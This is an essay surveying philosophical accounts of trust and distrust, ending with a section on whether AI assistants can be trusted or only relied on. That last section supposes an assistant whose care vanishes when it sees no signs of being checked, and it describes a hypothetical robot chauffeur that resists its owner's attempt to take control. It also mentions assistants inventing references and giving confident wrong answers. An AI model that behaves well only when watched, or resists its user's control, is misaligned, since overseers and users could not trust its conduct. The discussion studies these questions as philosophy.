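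In practice, they would be hard to tell apart. Martin may know that Helen blushes whenever anyone speaks sharply to her, in which case he is interpreting the blush using information that Joan lacks. Philosophers who think that trust is a belief emphasize this possibility.

The case may be more revealing after the mystery is solved. Suppose the caretaker confesses. Keith believes the confession, but he still distrusts Helen and recounts the takings after her at the next concert. If Helen had confessed instead, Martin would have believed her, but he might still have found himself about to hand her the key.

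### Affective looping

Keith's distrust persists despite the evidence, and it can also give him new reasons for distrust. Jones wrote in 1996 that people who trust or distrust someone tend to look for evidence that supports their attitude, and in 2019 she called this process *affective looping*. In its simplest form, an emotional state "provides grounds for its own continuance", as Mackenzie quotes her. Because Keith distrusts Helen, her blush looks guilty to him, and he then takes it as one more reason to distrust her.

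A loop can also involve a second emotion. Keith's distrust may give him grounds for contempt, and contempt makes Helen's unpaid tea look like meanness, which he takes as further reason to distrust her. In the talk *Trust Distrust and Affective Looping*, Jones (2018) named fear and contempt among the emotions that drive out trust, and compassion among those that drive out distrust. If Keith learned that Helen had been nursing a sick husband all winter, he might start to see the blush differently, even though the news has no bearing on who took the money.

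In a loop, the emotion changes how people interpret someone's actions and motives, so their distrust seems justified to them. Keith would sincerely say that he was going by the evidence. Jones stressed that the emotion does more than cause another feeling. A headache can make a person suspicious, but nobody thinks of it as a reason for suspicion.

Loops can spread an attitude to new areas and to other people. Keith may begin to doubt what Helen says about the rehearsal dates, and if he talks about her enough, half the choir may come to share his view. Jones thinks that whole climates of trust and distrust form this way, and that populist politicians know how to create distrust by stirring up fear and contempt. But she does not think a loop is always good when it entrenches trust or always bad when it entrenches distrust. For example, a tenant may be better off if their wariness of a crooked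 landlord reinforces itself.

People also differ in what Jones calls *basal security*, their underlying stance toward the prospect of risk from others. She draws on attachment theory, which traces people's later relationships partly to the security of their early ones. In Mackenzie's example, a woman who feels secure in her attachment to her partner is unlikely to look for signs of infidelity or to notice them, while an insecure woman searches for them constantly, even when there is hardly anything to find.

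Trust can still respond to evidence. Mackenzie says that how strongly it resists depends on how much the truster needs the relationship and has invested in it. She illustrates this with Fiona McFarlane's novel *The Night Guest*, in which Ruth, an isolated widow, comes to depend on Frida, a carer who is robbing her. At one point Ruth is certain that Frida is lying, yet finds it hard to believe that Frida would lie to her. She ends up distrusting her own mind as much as she distrusts Frida.

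A novel and a quarrel in a choir can help us understand looping, but they can't show how common or strong it is. Those are questions for psychologists, and an account of what trust is can't answer them.

### Becker, Lahno and Faulkner

Lawrence Becker's *Trust as Noncognitive Security About Motives* also describes a kind of trust that isn't a belief. This trust is a settled sense of security about other people's motives, which doesn't depend on beliefs about whether they are trustworthy and need not focus on anyone in particular. A citizen who has it may think her government incompetent without suspecting it of malice. This is close to Jones's basal security, but Jones treats it as the background to trust in particular people, while Becker counts it as a form of trust in its own right.

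Bernd Lahno distinguished the behaviour, beliefs and feelings involved in trust, and argued in *On the Emotional Character of Trust* (2001) that genuine trust is an emotional attitude. He is closer to Jones than to Becker because he focuses on how a truster sees a particular person. But he requires a sense of connection through shared aims, values or norms, rather than Jones's optimism about goodwill. He doubted that more information or added sanctions could solve the problem of trust, because trust partly determines what a truster will believe.

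In *Testimony and Trust*, Paul Faulkner (2020) separates *predictive trust*, which is reliance plus a belief about what will happen, from *affective trust*, in which the truster relies on someone to do something and expects that reliance to move them to do it. Affective trust in this sense requires neither goodwill nor a warm feeling. Someone who arrives at the office without her keys may trust predictively that a colleague is already in, because he always comes early. If he has overslept, she can be disappointed but can't feel betrayed. If she had phoned the night before and asked him to let her in, she would have been trusting *him*, and expecting her need to give him a reason to get up.

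In Faulkner's affective sense of trust, a person can trust someone to come without believing that he will. She may know that he is unreliable in the mornings and still expect it *of* him. Similarly, parents may lend a car to an unreliable teenager in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Some philosophers would say that the parents are hoping rather than trusting, because trust requires more confidence.

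Faulkner applies the distinction to what people tell one another. We can believe a speaker because she has a good record, as we believe a thermometer, or we can take her word for it. A speaker who wants us to take her word may resent being treated like a thermometer. If we do take her word and then find out that she was guessing, we feel let down even if she guessed correctly.

### Does trust need goodwill?

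The most obvious objection to Baier and the early Jones is that we often trust people, such as strangers, without assuming they have any goodwill toward us. Similarly, a patient can trust a doctor to be thorough without supposing that the doctor likes her. Too much kindness might even get in the way. *Demoralising Trust* mentions a doctor so anxious to spare a patient's feelings that she holds back a bad diagnosis, which the patient trusts her not to do.

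Relying on someone's goodwill doesn't seem to be sufficient for trust either. Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Jones's added expectation doesn't obviously rule out this case, because the trickster also expects the victim to respond to the thought that he is counting on her. Zac Cogley replies that trusters believe the other person *owes* them goodwill, which no trickster believes about his victim. This also explains why a trickster whose scheme fails has no right to feel betrayed.

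Jones later came to think that the problem was the word "goodwill". In *Trustworthiness* (2012), she argues that if goodwill means friendly feeling, the account excludes most of the people we trust. If it also covers honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it means little more than having some good motive, which may not concern the truster at all. Even the weaker requirement that the trustee bear no ill will is doubtful. Jones describes waking up in a mood to snarl at the whole world and still coming through for people who are counting on her.

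She therefore replaced goodwill with a simpler condition. People are trustworthy toward someone in a given area if they are competent in it and would treat the fact that this person is counting on them as a compelling reason to act. A compelling reason can be outweighed, though not easily, so a friend who misses your birthday dinner to take a child to hospital is still trustworthy. Someone may respond this way out of friendship, professional conscience or decency, but the account doesn't require any particular motive.

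Jones uses an example to show why fear doesn't qualify as responsiveness to what someone is counting on. A frightened servant carefully tracks his master's expectations, so he looks very responsive. But if he knows he won't be punished on a particular occasion, he stops caring what his master is counting on, even though he still fears him. He had tracked his master's expectations only to predict when he would be punished.

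Jones makes the same argument against Hardin's encapsulated interest, using Hardin's own example from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer lends regimental funds to the merchant Trifonov, and both profit while the arrangement lasts. When the officer loses his posting, Trifonov keeps the last loan and denies that he ever received one, though for years he had acted as if the officer's interests mattered to him. The argument works well when the trusted person values the relationship only for what it brings in. It works less well when that person values a friendship for its own sake, because treating a friend's dependence as a reason to act is part of being a friend. Hardin could fairly say that his account covers such people too.

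Given the difficulties with goodwill, Bennett argues more broadly that trusters expect a person to act out of a commitment, which may be to a project or another person and need not be moral. This account fits colleagues who trust each other to do good work without having a view of each other's characters.

Jones dropped goodwill from her account of trust but still held that trust is affective. Her 2012 paper is mainly about what makes people trustworthy, and her work on looping came later. Her revised view is close to Faulkner's because both centre on whether the other person will respond to being counted on.

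### Information and incentives

On an affective account, trust is partly independent of information, because a fact's effect on trust depends on the attitude a person already has. The same report of a missing £600 barely affects Martin but confirms what Keith already thought. Trust may also lag behind a change of belief, as when Keith's distrust outlasted the caretaker's confession. Information should therefore have more effect on someone like Joan, who has not yet formed an attitude, than on someone who has.

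But no one in this debate denies that evidence can change trust. Mackenzie's secure woman loses her trust once the signs of infidelity become overwhelming, and she then reinterprets her partner's past behaviour. Trust can also be criticised on the affective view. Jones compares it to fear, which is a fitting response to danger but a mistaken response to a harmless spider. Similarly, trust is fitting when the other person is trustworthy, however the trust came about. Jones also wants trustworthy people to signal what others can count on them for, and thinks certification boards can help. These signals would be pointless if trusters ignored them.

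On this view, incentives can give us grounds for relying on people without giving us what trust expects. Baier called trust an alternative to vigilance and the threat of sanctions. She imagines a wife who counts on her husband's fidelity because she controls the money and has reliable spies. The wife may predict his behavior very well, but she isn't trusting him. Similarly, if patients learn that a surgeon takes care only because she fears a lawsuit, the size of the damages may give them a very good reason to keep relying on her, but what they have learned counts against trusting her.

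Incentives don't always damage trust, and they can change what people do and therefore whether it is sensible to rely on them. Jones suggests that incentives could even make people more trustworthy. She thinks that most of us already feel some pull to help when others count on us, but that other interests often outweigh it. For example, an adviser who earns a commission on one product may want to help her clients and still steer them toward it. Paying her a flat salary instead would remove that competing interest, though it wouldn't give her a new reason to help them.

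## Can trust be rational if it resists evidence?

Martin and Joan heard the same facts about the missing choir money, but Martin's estimate of Helen's honesty didn't change. If trust generally works like this, it seems a poor guide to whom we should rely on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the worry that people who reflect carefully on whether to trust someone may stop trusting in the process.

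On a *doxastic* account, trust is, or at least includes, a belief that the trustee is trustworthy. This offers one way to defend the rationality of trust, because we can judge it by the standards we apply to other beliefs. But defenders of this account also have to explain why trust so often seems to ignore evidence.

### Why trust might be a belief

Drama students play a game in which one of them stands in a circle with her eyes closed and falls backwards for the others to catch. Richard Holton thought that she can decide to trust the others without believing that they will catch her. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, replies that the student might be doing one of two things. She may ask herself whether she trusts the others and conclude that they will catch her, which Hieronymi calls *full-fledged trust*. Any fear the student still feels is then like a fear of the dark, and she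 can dismiss it. Or she may remain in doubt but fall anyway, because refusing would hurt the others' feelings. Hieronymi calls this *entrusting*. The student's fear then reflects her own honest assessment, and she can only decide that falling is worth the risk.

An example suggests why entrusting is the lesser of the two. You have arranged to meet a friend for dinner, and then you hear that all her other friends are celebrating a promotion that evening at her favourite restaurant. You doubt that she will come, but you go and wait for her. If you tell her this when she arrives, she will notice that you doubted her, and she probably won't be flattered that you decided to trust her.

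According to Hieronymi, no argument about the usefulness of trust can remove such a doubt. To believe something is to settle the question of whether it is true, and only reasons that bear on its truth can settle that question. Suppose the chairman tells Joan that the choir will fall apart unless everyone trusts Helen. Joan may agree, but she has then concluded only that trusting Helen would be good for the choir. She may wish she could trust Helen, or hand her the key to keep the peace, but she has no more reason than before to think that Helen didn't take the money. Hieronymi concludes that the more people need reasons about the usefulness of trust to support their trust, the less they trust.

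Even some opponents of doxastic accounts accept part of this. In *The practical rationality of trust*, Faulkner (2014) argues that people act out of trust rather than for some end, so wanting the benefits of trust isn't enough to make anyone trust.

Hieronymi also compares two cases of betrayed trust. In the first, you tell a friend a secret, fully confident that she will keep it. In the second, you doubt that she will, but tell her anyway because you think friends ought to confide in each other. She repeats the secret in both cases. Hieronymi thinks you would be more deeply betrayed in the first, because your friend would have betrayed your faith in her as well as your secret. In the second, you could at least console yourself that you knew the risk and chose to take it. Most people would probably agree, though someone who had suppressed her doubts for the sake of friendship might feel just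 as betrayed.

Doxastic accounts also explain why it seems impossible to trust people while believing that they are untrustworthy in the matter at hand. If trust includes the belief that they are trustworthy, the truster would have to believe a contradiction, which nobody can do knowingly. But this supports doxastic accounts less than it first appears to, because Holton's view can explain it too. Keren notes in *Trust and Belief* that Holton also thought we can't trust people to do something if we believe they won't do it. On Holton's view, though, a truster can be undecided, so trust may rule out the belief that they won't do it without requiring the belief that they will.

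Hieronymi accepts that people also use the word "trust" more loosely, for any decision to risk betrayal. In this sense, someone who leaves her life savings with a cousin she doubts trusts him a great deal. Hieronymi argues convincingly that the usefulness of trusting someone can't produce confidence in them. Her claim that trust, properly speaking, is confidence is harder to prove, and she presents this stricter sense as a natural refinement of the ordinary one.

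### Trust without belief, and belief without trust

In another of Holton's examples, a friend accused of something asks you to trust her when she says she is innocent. You don't yet believe she is sincere. Holton thought you could decide to trust her to be sincere and, as a result, come to believe what she says. If you already believed her, you would arguably not need to trust her.

Hieronymi replies that people can choose to fall backwards despite their doubts, but they can't choose to believe that way. Even if your decision somehow caused the belief, you would see that it came from your wish to support your friend and not from anything that bears on her innocence. Insofar as you were rational, you would then lose the belief. You could still give her the benefit of the doubt and defend her to other people, but you wouldn't be believing her, which is what she asked you to do.

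Keren adds that anyone who denies that trust involves belief must explain why taking people's word for something always means believing it. Fear doesn't require a matching belief, as the example of the nervous passenger showed. If trust were like fear, we should sometimes be able to take people's word for something without believing it, which is hard to imagine. Doxastic accounts therefore have the better case for trust in what people tell us.

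They have more difficulty with belief that comes without trust. Keith still counted the takings after Helen even though the caretaker had confessed. He might eventually become convinced that she is perfectly honest and still go on counting. Holton's confidence trickster may also be sure of his victim's honesty without trusting her. Trust therefore can't be only the belief that someone is trustworthy, though it may still include that belief.

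Hieronymi looks for the missing part in how the belief is supported. If you expect to be at a lecture tomorrow, that is probably because the topic interests you and you assume you will act on that reason, not because you have consulted your attendance record. Hieronymi suggests that when we trust other people, we think about them in much the same way. Your counting on a friend to tell the truth gives her a reason to do so, and you assume she is the kind of person who will act on it. Hieronymi admits that this is only a sketch and, in particular, that she has yet to explain what it means to rely on other people's reasons directly, instead of treating them as more evidence about what those people will do.

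### Reasons not to check

Keren gives a different account of what trust adds to belief. When we trust people, we believe they are trustworthy and therefore see a reason not to take precautions against their letting us down. Keren calls this a *preemptive reason*, a term the legal philosopher Joseph Raz used to explain authority. A preemptive reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, a soldier who receives an order has a reason not to act on his own view of the plan.

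Suppose a shop owner leaves an employee alone with a lot of money in the till. If she switches on a camera to watch him, she doesn't trust him, even if she firmly believes that he won't steal. But if she switches it on to make a training film, she may trust him completely. And if she is so nervous that she forgets to switch it on, forgetting isn't a sign of trust. Her trust depends on whether she sees a reason not to guard against theft.

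That reason must also come from what the truster believes about the trustee. In another of Keren's examples, a captain orders a sergeant to act as if he trusts a certain private. The sergeant has a reason to drop his precautions, but he may obey without trusting the private.

When we rely on what people tell us, our main precaution is to weigh other evidence. In a chapter on epistemic trust, Keren argues that believing a speaker is trustworthy gives us a good reason not to take this precaution. Suppose two doctors examine a patient separately and then compare their conclusions. If they agree, each has better grounds for the diagnosis than before. But if each had just taken the other's word, neither would have any grounds, and they would have to give up the diagnosis once they found this out. Keren argues that we can explain the difference only if taking someone's word means setting aside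 our own evidence.

If trusting someone gives us a reason not to take precautions, that helps to explain why trust resists evidence, because looking into the evidence is a precaution. Suppose two parents ring home during the interval of a play and hear their son crying in the background. They may remind each other that they can trust the babysitter, and go back to their seats. They have noticed the crying, but they treat her trustworthiness as a reason not to worry about it. Keren doubts that an emotion could provide such a reason. Someone afraid of a small dog may forget all the times it has been harmless, but if you remind her of them, she won't cite her fear as a reason to ignore them.

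Keren can also explain why trust often doesn't survive close examination. Baier compared trust to a fragile plant that may die if someone inspects its roots, even if they were healthy. Emotions usually survive examination better. A nervous passenger, for example, can study accident statistics and still be afraid. Trust's fragility is much easier to explain if trusting means not checking than if trust is like fear.

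Keren's account works less well for evidence that a truster hardly notices. Martin never decided to disregard the cash payment or to interpret Helen's blush charitably. Keren says that people who respond to reasons against taking precautions will also shift their attention away from awkward evidence. That may be true, but it is close to what Jones had already said about emotions. Keith's distrust is a bigger problem for the account. It resists evidence as stubbornly as Martin's trust does, but people who distrust someone have every reason to check, so a reason against checking can't explain their resistance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise suggests that Keren may be able to explain affective looping in trust, but perhaps not in distrust.

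Keren's account therefore better explains the parents at the theatre, while the affective account better explains first impressions and distrust. The two are compatible, because Keren allows that trust may involve a feeling as well as a belief.

Even if trust gives us a reason not to check, we can't sensibly ignore all evidence against the person we trust. Children cry with good babysitters too, so the parents lose little by going back to the play. But if a neighbour rang to say that the babysitter had gone out and left the boy alone, the babysitter's trustworthiness would be in question, so the parents couldn't use it as a reason to ignore the call. How much evidence they should ignore depends on how good their grounds were for trusting her.

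### Trusting for a purpose

Judith Baker distinguished two ways trust might be rational. It is rational in a *truth-directed* way when the truster has good reason to think the trustee is trustworthy, and in an *end-directed* way when trusting serves a worthwhile purpose. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that patients in an emergency room may be rational to trust the doctors simply because doing so keeps them calm in a situation they can hardly control.

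If Hieronymi is right, staying calm is a reason for a patient to *want* to trust her doctors, but it can't be the reason she trusts them. She can only encourage trust indirectly, perhaps by watching how competently the nurses work. Baker concluded instead, as Keren explains, that trust's resistance to evidence should make us reconsider the standards of rationality we apply to beliefs. She didn't argue that trust isn't a belief.

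Philosophers call it *therapeutic trust* when parents lend a car to an unreliable teenager in the hope of encouraging responsibility. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, gives an example from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Bishop Myriel takes in Jean Valjean, a newly released convict, who steals his silver. When the police bring Valjean back, Myriel denies that there was any theft and gives him the candlesticks as well. He then tells Valjean not to forget his promise to become an honest man, though Valjean has made no such promise.

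On Hieronymi's view, Myriel entrusts the silver to Valjean without fully trusting him. Keren points out that in ordinary cases, such as the parents and the teenager, the truster usually sees some good in the other person, so it is hard to tell whether any belief is involved. Keren therefore imagines Anne, who has grave doubts about her mother-in-law and doesn't expect her to change. Anne would like to please her husband, who would be much happier if she trusted his mother. She can act as if she does, but it is hard to see how she could really trust her mother-in-law without losing at least some of her doubts. The example seems to favour a doxastic account.

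Victoria McGeer takes almost the opposite view from Hieronymi. She thinks trust is more substantial when the available evidence doesn't support it, because it then involves hope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McGeer thinks this hope can have "a galvanizing effect" on how trustees see themselves. If they try to live up to it, the truster's hope is partly self-fulfilling.

Coleman's arithmetic can illustrate how this might work. In an example of Holton's, a shopkeeper hires a man convicted of petty theft to work the till. Suppose she gains 10 if he is honest and loses 30 if he steals, so the threshold is again 0.75. The probability that he will be honest is 0.6 if people treat him as a thief, but 0.85 if he sees that she has faith in him. Given the effect of her trust, she should hire him. But if her trust would raise the probability only to 0.7, she would lose 2 on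 average, even if she sincerely hoped he would be honest.

McGeer has therefore shown that therapeutic trust can sometimes be rational in a truth-directed way. But defenders of doxastic accounts can accept this, because a shopkeeper who knew these figures would believe the man would probably be honest once she trusted him.

Hieronymi and McGeer may still disagree about how it feels to be trusted by someone who doubts you. Hieronymi thinks people can fairly complain about it, whereas McGeer expects them to live up to the trust. Both could be right, but about different people. Hieronymi herself observes that people who find your doubts reasonable may welcome the chance to prove themselves, while people who find them unreasonable may resent your efforts as high-handed, so the man on the till would probably be more grateful than Helen.

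### What makes trust justified?

Most people deciding whether to trust someone don't have figures like the shopkeeper's. Hardin would have them update a rough estimate. Jones instead identified several factors that help determine whether trust is justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these include the domain, the social or political climate, and how good the truster usually is at trusting.

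How much reason we need to trust someone depends on the domain. We need less to trust a stranger with directions than with a child. The social climate also matters, because trust may be a sensible default in a town where people usually deal honestly with each other, but not where fraud is common or one group routinely exploits another.

The truster's own record is a less obvious factor because it is evidence about the truster, not the trustee. Someone who has fallen for three charming but dishonest builders should be wary of warm feelings about a fourth, and someone who has wrongly suspected a dozen honest builders should be equally wary of their suspicions. This record is especially important if Jones is right that trust and distrust affect how people interpret the rest of the evidence.

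The size of the possible loss matters too. In the shopkeeper's case, if it rose from 30 to 90 while the gain stayed at 10, the threshold would rise from 0.75 to 0.9. Common sense also suggests that people should be able to give good reasons for their trust when a lot is at stake.

But people can't always examine their reasons for trusting someone. Baier thought that these reasons are often too numerous and varied to consider consciously, and that they may include details as subtle as body language. Philosophers known as *externalists* therefore hold that trust is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the truster knows that the process is reliable. An experienced nurse may have good grounds for distrusting a new colleague even if she can't say what they are. Another nurse's distrust may feel the same but come from prejudice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects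 that externalism doesn't require either nurse to reflect on her reasons. If they considered their track records, as Jones recommends, they might discover which of them has better judgement.

These factors are a sensible checklist, but a list can't show how to weigh them against each other. For example, a good judge of character in a town full of fraudsters would still have to decide how far to rely on her own judgement.

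### Following the evidence or going beyond it

Simpson thinks that philosophers were wrong to look for a single attitude called trust. Business rivals who agree to fix prices may trust one another out of pure calculation, without affection or optimism. A two-year-old trusts her father to give her breakfast but has no idea of holding him responsible if he doesn't. He argues that we should instead ask why trust is valuable, and he identifies two main kinds. *Evidence-constrained* trust responds mainly to reasons for thinking that someone is trustworthy, while trust that goes *beyond the evidence* responds mainly to the value of respect and friendship.

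Trust lets us do much more than we could alone, but only if we trust the right people, and we need evidence to identify them. Trust also matters because of what it expresses. If you ask a passer-by the way to the station, thank her, and then immediately ask the person next to her, you insult her, even if you only wanted to be sure. The players Dunning and colleagues studied may have been trying to avoid a similar insult.

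Sometimes we can't have both benefits. Simpson discusses an example that McGeer takes from George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, in which plausible rumours circulate that the young doctor Lydgate has taken a bribe. Two of Dorothea's friends want to wait for evidence that clears him, but she refuses to withhold judgement, because doubting him would mean repudiating her friendship with him. She can avoid the risk of being wrong about him only by risking the friendship.

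Simpson concludes that trust should normally follow the evidence. The main exception he suggests is when people need to repair trust after a betrayal. He thinks it is usually rational to begin by trusting people without investigating them, as long as we are prepared to stop. He also argues that trust which follows the evidence can be good for relationships, since the people we trust usually expect it. A surgeon, for example, would probably rather patients trusted her for her skill than out of politeness.

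If there are several kinds of trust, Hieronymi's and McGeer's accounts needn't compete, since Hieronymi describes confidence and McGeer describes hope. But Dorothea's dilemma remains. Simpson says only that trust should *normally* follow the evidence, so her case might be an exception, but showing that would take a further argument. Her trust may also have more evidence behind it than it seems to, because she knows Lydgate better than most of the town does.

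### Baier's moral test

People can have good evidence for trusting each other and still be in a bad relationship. The employer with the daydreams failed Baier's moral test because his staff would have stopped trusting him if they had discovered his motive. The test also applies to the methods people rely on to keep someone's trust. Suppose a widower lets an accountant manage his savings. If she keeps his trust by doing careful work, he can learn this without trusting her any less. But if she keeps it by sending him statements too complicated to follow, he would probably stop trusting her once he realised what she was doing.

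Simpson similarly notes that two people who both know that their cooperation rests on trust may come to trust each other more, whereas deceit and manipulation work only while hidden. But threats can work in the open. A blackmailer's victim knows why she is paying and keeps paying. We therefore have to ask whether trust would survive the discovery of what the arrangement rests on, not just whether the arrangement would continue.

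Trusters have difficulty applying the test themselves because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they often can't gather the information they need without ceasing to trust the other person. If the widower goes through the accountant's private letters to discover her motives, he has already stopped trusting her. His daughter or a regulator might investigate on his behalf. But even if the relationship passed the test, his savings might not be safe, because the accountant could be devoted to him, hide nothing, and still be bad at arithmetic.

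## Can an AI assistant be trusted, or only relied on?

Suppose the widower dismisses his accountant and lets an AI assistant look after his savings. He can easily check its arithmetic, but it is hard to say how he would check whether it was devoted to him. Many philosophers think it makes no sense to ask whether a machine is devoted to someone. On their view, people can rely on an AI system as they rely on a clock. But they think it is a *category mistake* to talk about trusting one, like asking what Tuesday weighs.

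### The category-mistake argument

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) directed this argument at a group of experts advising the European Commission. The group had proposed in 2019 that AI technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it.

Ryan says trusters are confident the trustee will do something, believe the trustee competent to do it, and are vulnerable if the trustee fails. He accepts that all this can be true of AI. Passengers in a self-driving car can be confident of arriving, think the car drives well, and be badly hurt if they are wrong. But he adds that a trustee must be able to betray the truster and have the right sort of motive, and he thinks no car can meet either requirement.

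The motive a trustee needs depends on the theory of trust. Affective accounts require goodwill, and Ryan argues that an AI system can't have any because nothing matters to it. A programmer could make it imitate concern, but it would still feel none. On other accounts, we expect trustees to do what they ought to and to take the blame if they don't, and Ryan thinks we can't sensibly blame an AI. Only accounts like Gambetta's, which treat trust as a prediction, leave motives out. AI meets their conditions, but Ryan replies that these accounts describe reliance and not trust.

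He illustrates the point about betrayal with a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, so he tells Johnny-Bot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take over. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that accusing Johnny-Bot of betrayal would be unfair because its programming left it no alternative.

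Ryan also worries that calling a car trustworthy makes it easier for the manufacturer to blame the car when faulty software causes a crash. He prefers the term "reliable AI". Hatherley similarly argues in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* that medical AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy. Ryan's worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people can't trust machines. People trust employees and still hold the employer responsible when something goes wrong.

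Ryan says that an owner whose dog tears up the couch can be disappointed in the dog but not betrayed by it. This example is awkward for his view because a dog may be very fond of its owner, so a lack of feeling can't be the whole reason why betrayal seems the wrong word. The dog doesn't understand what its owner is counting on it to do, and can't answer for failing to do it. If that is the real obstacle, discovering that an AI system had feelings wouldn't be enough to show that we could trust it.

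### Holton's participant stance

Ryan assumes that trust depends on what the trustee is like, while Holton focuses more on the truster. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holton thinks that trusters take a *participant stance* towards the trustee, treating them as a person responsible for their actions rather than as an object. When we trust someone, this includes being ready to feel betrayed. Users who argue with an assistant, thank it, and feel wronged when it invents a reference are taking at least part of this stance.

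But people can take the stance where it doesn't belong, as when they swear at a vending machine. Critics complain that Holton doesn't explain when a feeling of betrayal is justified. Jones, for example, points out that a trustee might fail by accident.

In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) describes one possible explanation from philosophers who doubt that corporations can be morally responsible. They think that when we resent people, we want them to acknowledge what they did and feel some of the pain they caused. An assistant will apologise as often as a user likes, but if it feels nothing, its apology doesn't give a resentful user what they want.

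Holton's account therefore suggests that people can trust an assistant, but not that they should. Ryan partly accepts this, because he describes such attitudes as *misplaced trust*, which is still trust, just as a misplaced fear of spiders is still fear. Much of the disagreement is then about whether trust in an AI is ever appropriate rather than whether it exists.

### Whose commitment is it?

On Hawley's account, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The commitment can come from a role or a promise, and it needn't be what motivates them. Someone who keeps an appointment purely out of habit is trustworthy in that respect. An AI system's lack of goodwill therefore doesn't prevent it from being trustworthy, but it does need a commitment.

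An assistant may produce the sentence "I'll check every figure twice", which a person would use to make a commitment. But people who make a commitment accept that others may hold them to it, and it's doubtful that an assistant does. Simion and Kelp try to avoid this difficulty by deriving obligations from functions. According to *Beyond the algorithm* (Song, Savulescu and Dunn, 2026), Simion and Kelp think an AI system has some functions that its designers intended and others that it acquires through a history of successful performance. On this view, a system that is strongly disposed to fulfil both kinds is as trustworthy as possible.

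J. Adam Carter questions whether something without consciousness or intentions can have obligations. A heart ought to pump blood in the sense that this is its function, but a heart that stops hasn't broken a commitment. Similarly, an assistant's function gives us a useful standard for judging it, but doesn't seem to give it a commitment of the kind Hawley had in mind.

The developer is a better candidate for trust than the assistant. Hawley allows that we can trust someone to keep a commitment made to another person. In her example, a parent trusts their daughter's friend to take the daughter home from a party because the friend promised the daughter. Similarly, users could trust a developer to keep a promise it made to a regulator.

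Some developers also publish principles for how their assistants should behave. Suppose one principle is that the assistant should admit when it doesn't know something, but it gives the widower a confident but wrong guess about his tax. If the company promised that the assistant would *always* admit ignorance, it has broken its promise. If it promised only to train and test the assistant with that aim, it may have kept its promise, even though the widower loses money. Since no developer can guarantee every answer, it is usually safer to read such principles as promises to try. On that reading, the widower can trust the company to try to make the assistant admit ignorance, but he can only rely on the assistant to do so.

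Hawley doubted that we can trust groups such as companies. According to Bennett, she thought that an organisation's statements come from its internal mechanisms and that it doesn't freely choose its words as a person does. She also thought that anger at an organisation is often really anger at its members or at wider society.

Bennett replies with the example of a factory that may be polluting a town's water. A resident can believe the company's public statements, read the evidence it sends to the regulator, or have the water tested. Only a resident who believes the statements depends on the company to have chosen its words honestly. Bennett concludes that we can trust a group if we think well of its commitments and its ability to act on them. This seems right about AI developers, who could have published different principles or none. Users of an assistant also have much the same options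 as the resident.

### Assistants with a trained character

Ryan limited his argument to *narrow AI* (systems built for specific tasks) and described their responses as predefined. That description fits Johnny-Bot better than it fits a current assistant, which answers questions nobody anticipated and whose developer may have trained it to be patient, candid and concerned about the user. We should therefore ask whether a trained character makes any difference.

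Song and colleagues doubt that fluent promises are enough to make an AI assistant trustworthy. They draw on the Confucian virtue of *xin*, or trustworthiness, which requires people to judge whether keeping their word is still right. Someone who promises to help a friend and then learns that the friend has committed murder should withhold the help. Language models may imitate the promise, but *xin* also requires ethical understanding. An assistant trained on general principles might well refuse to help the murderer too, so the refusal alone wouldn't show whether it had that understanding.

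Jones's later account is easier for an AI assistant to satisfy. It replaces goodwill with treating someone's dependence as a compelling reason to act. Suppose an assistant takes more care over an answer about medicines when the user mentions she will take the tablets tonight. This looks like a response to being counted on. But Jones's frightened servant also responded to what his master was counting on, and stopped once he knew he wouldn't be punished.

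Developers can partly test for the servant's kind of responsiveness by comparing the assistant's answers when it has signs that someone is checking them with its answers when it has none. If the care disappears without those signs, the assistant is like the servant. Care that persists across many such tests is good evidence of a stable disposition. On Jones's later account, an assistant with that disposition might be close to trustworthy, although a critic could still deny that it treats anything as a *reason*. On her 1996 account, it would not be trustworthy unless it also had goodwill, which these tests can't show.

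### Trusting a rope

Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that we can trust things that are not agents. He accepts that trust in people often involves their goodwill or responsiveness, but he thinks there is another form of trust, which we can also have in ropes, ladders and the ground. To trust something in this sense is to have an attitude of not questioning whether it will do its job. This attitude combines a disposition to accept that the thing will perform with a further disposition to turn aside doubts about it.

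A novice climber may know that modern ropes hardly ever break and still worry while hanging from one. She relies on the rope but doesn't yet trust it. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has novices jump off just above their last anchor point repeatedly until falling bores them, then climb a little higher and start again. Eventually they stop thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb, without coming to believe that the rope has motives.

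The same change can happen in reverse, and with people. Nguyen's opinion of other drivers stayed the same after one hit his car head-on, and he relied on them just as much. But he could no longer stop worrying about them.

Nguyen also thinks that objects can betray us in a way. We are annoyed when a shelf collapses, but the feeling is sharper when our memory starts to fail or a phone begins scrolling by itself, because we had made these things part of how we think and act. He doesn't claim that the phone deserves moral blame, so Ryan could reply that this is a different feeling that only shares the name "betrayal". Nguyen says that he cares more about the attitude than about what we call it.

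People can have this attitude towards an AI assistant. Someone who pastes an assistant's reply into an email without reading it has stopped questioning it. On Nguyen's account, such trust is not a category mistake, but it may still be unwise. A climbing rope has one job, so each fall it holds is good evidence that it will hold the next. An assistant answers questions on almost anything, and a hundred good recipes are very little evidence that it will be right about whether verapamil is safe with Paxlovid.

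Assistants also change. Nguyen points out that Google could alter how its search engine works without users noticing, and an update to an assistant could likewise make a user's months of experience with it out of date. He calls people *technologically gullible* if they build new technology into their lives too quickly.

Appropriate reliance requires users to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, whereas an unquestioning attitude lets them accept answers without checking. The two are partly compatible, because trust in Nguyen's sense can be limited to one subject and can survive an occasional doubt. Someone might trust a friend's knowledge of films and still question what the friend says about one film's cast. Ana did something similar when she rang the pharmacist about one answer from an assistant she had used happily for months.

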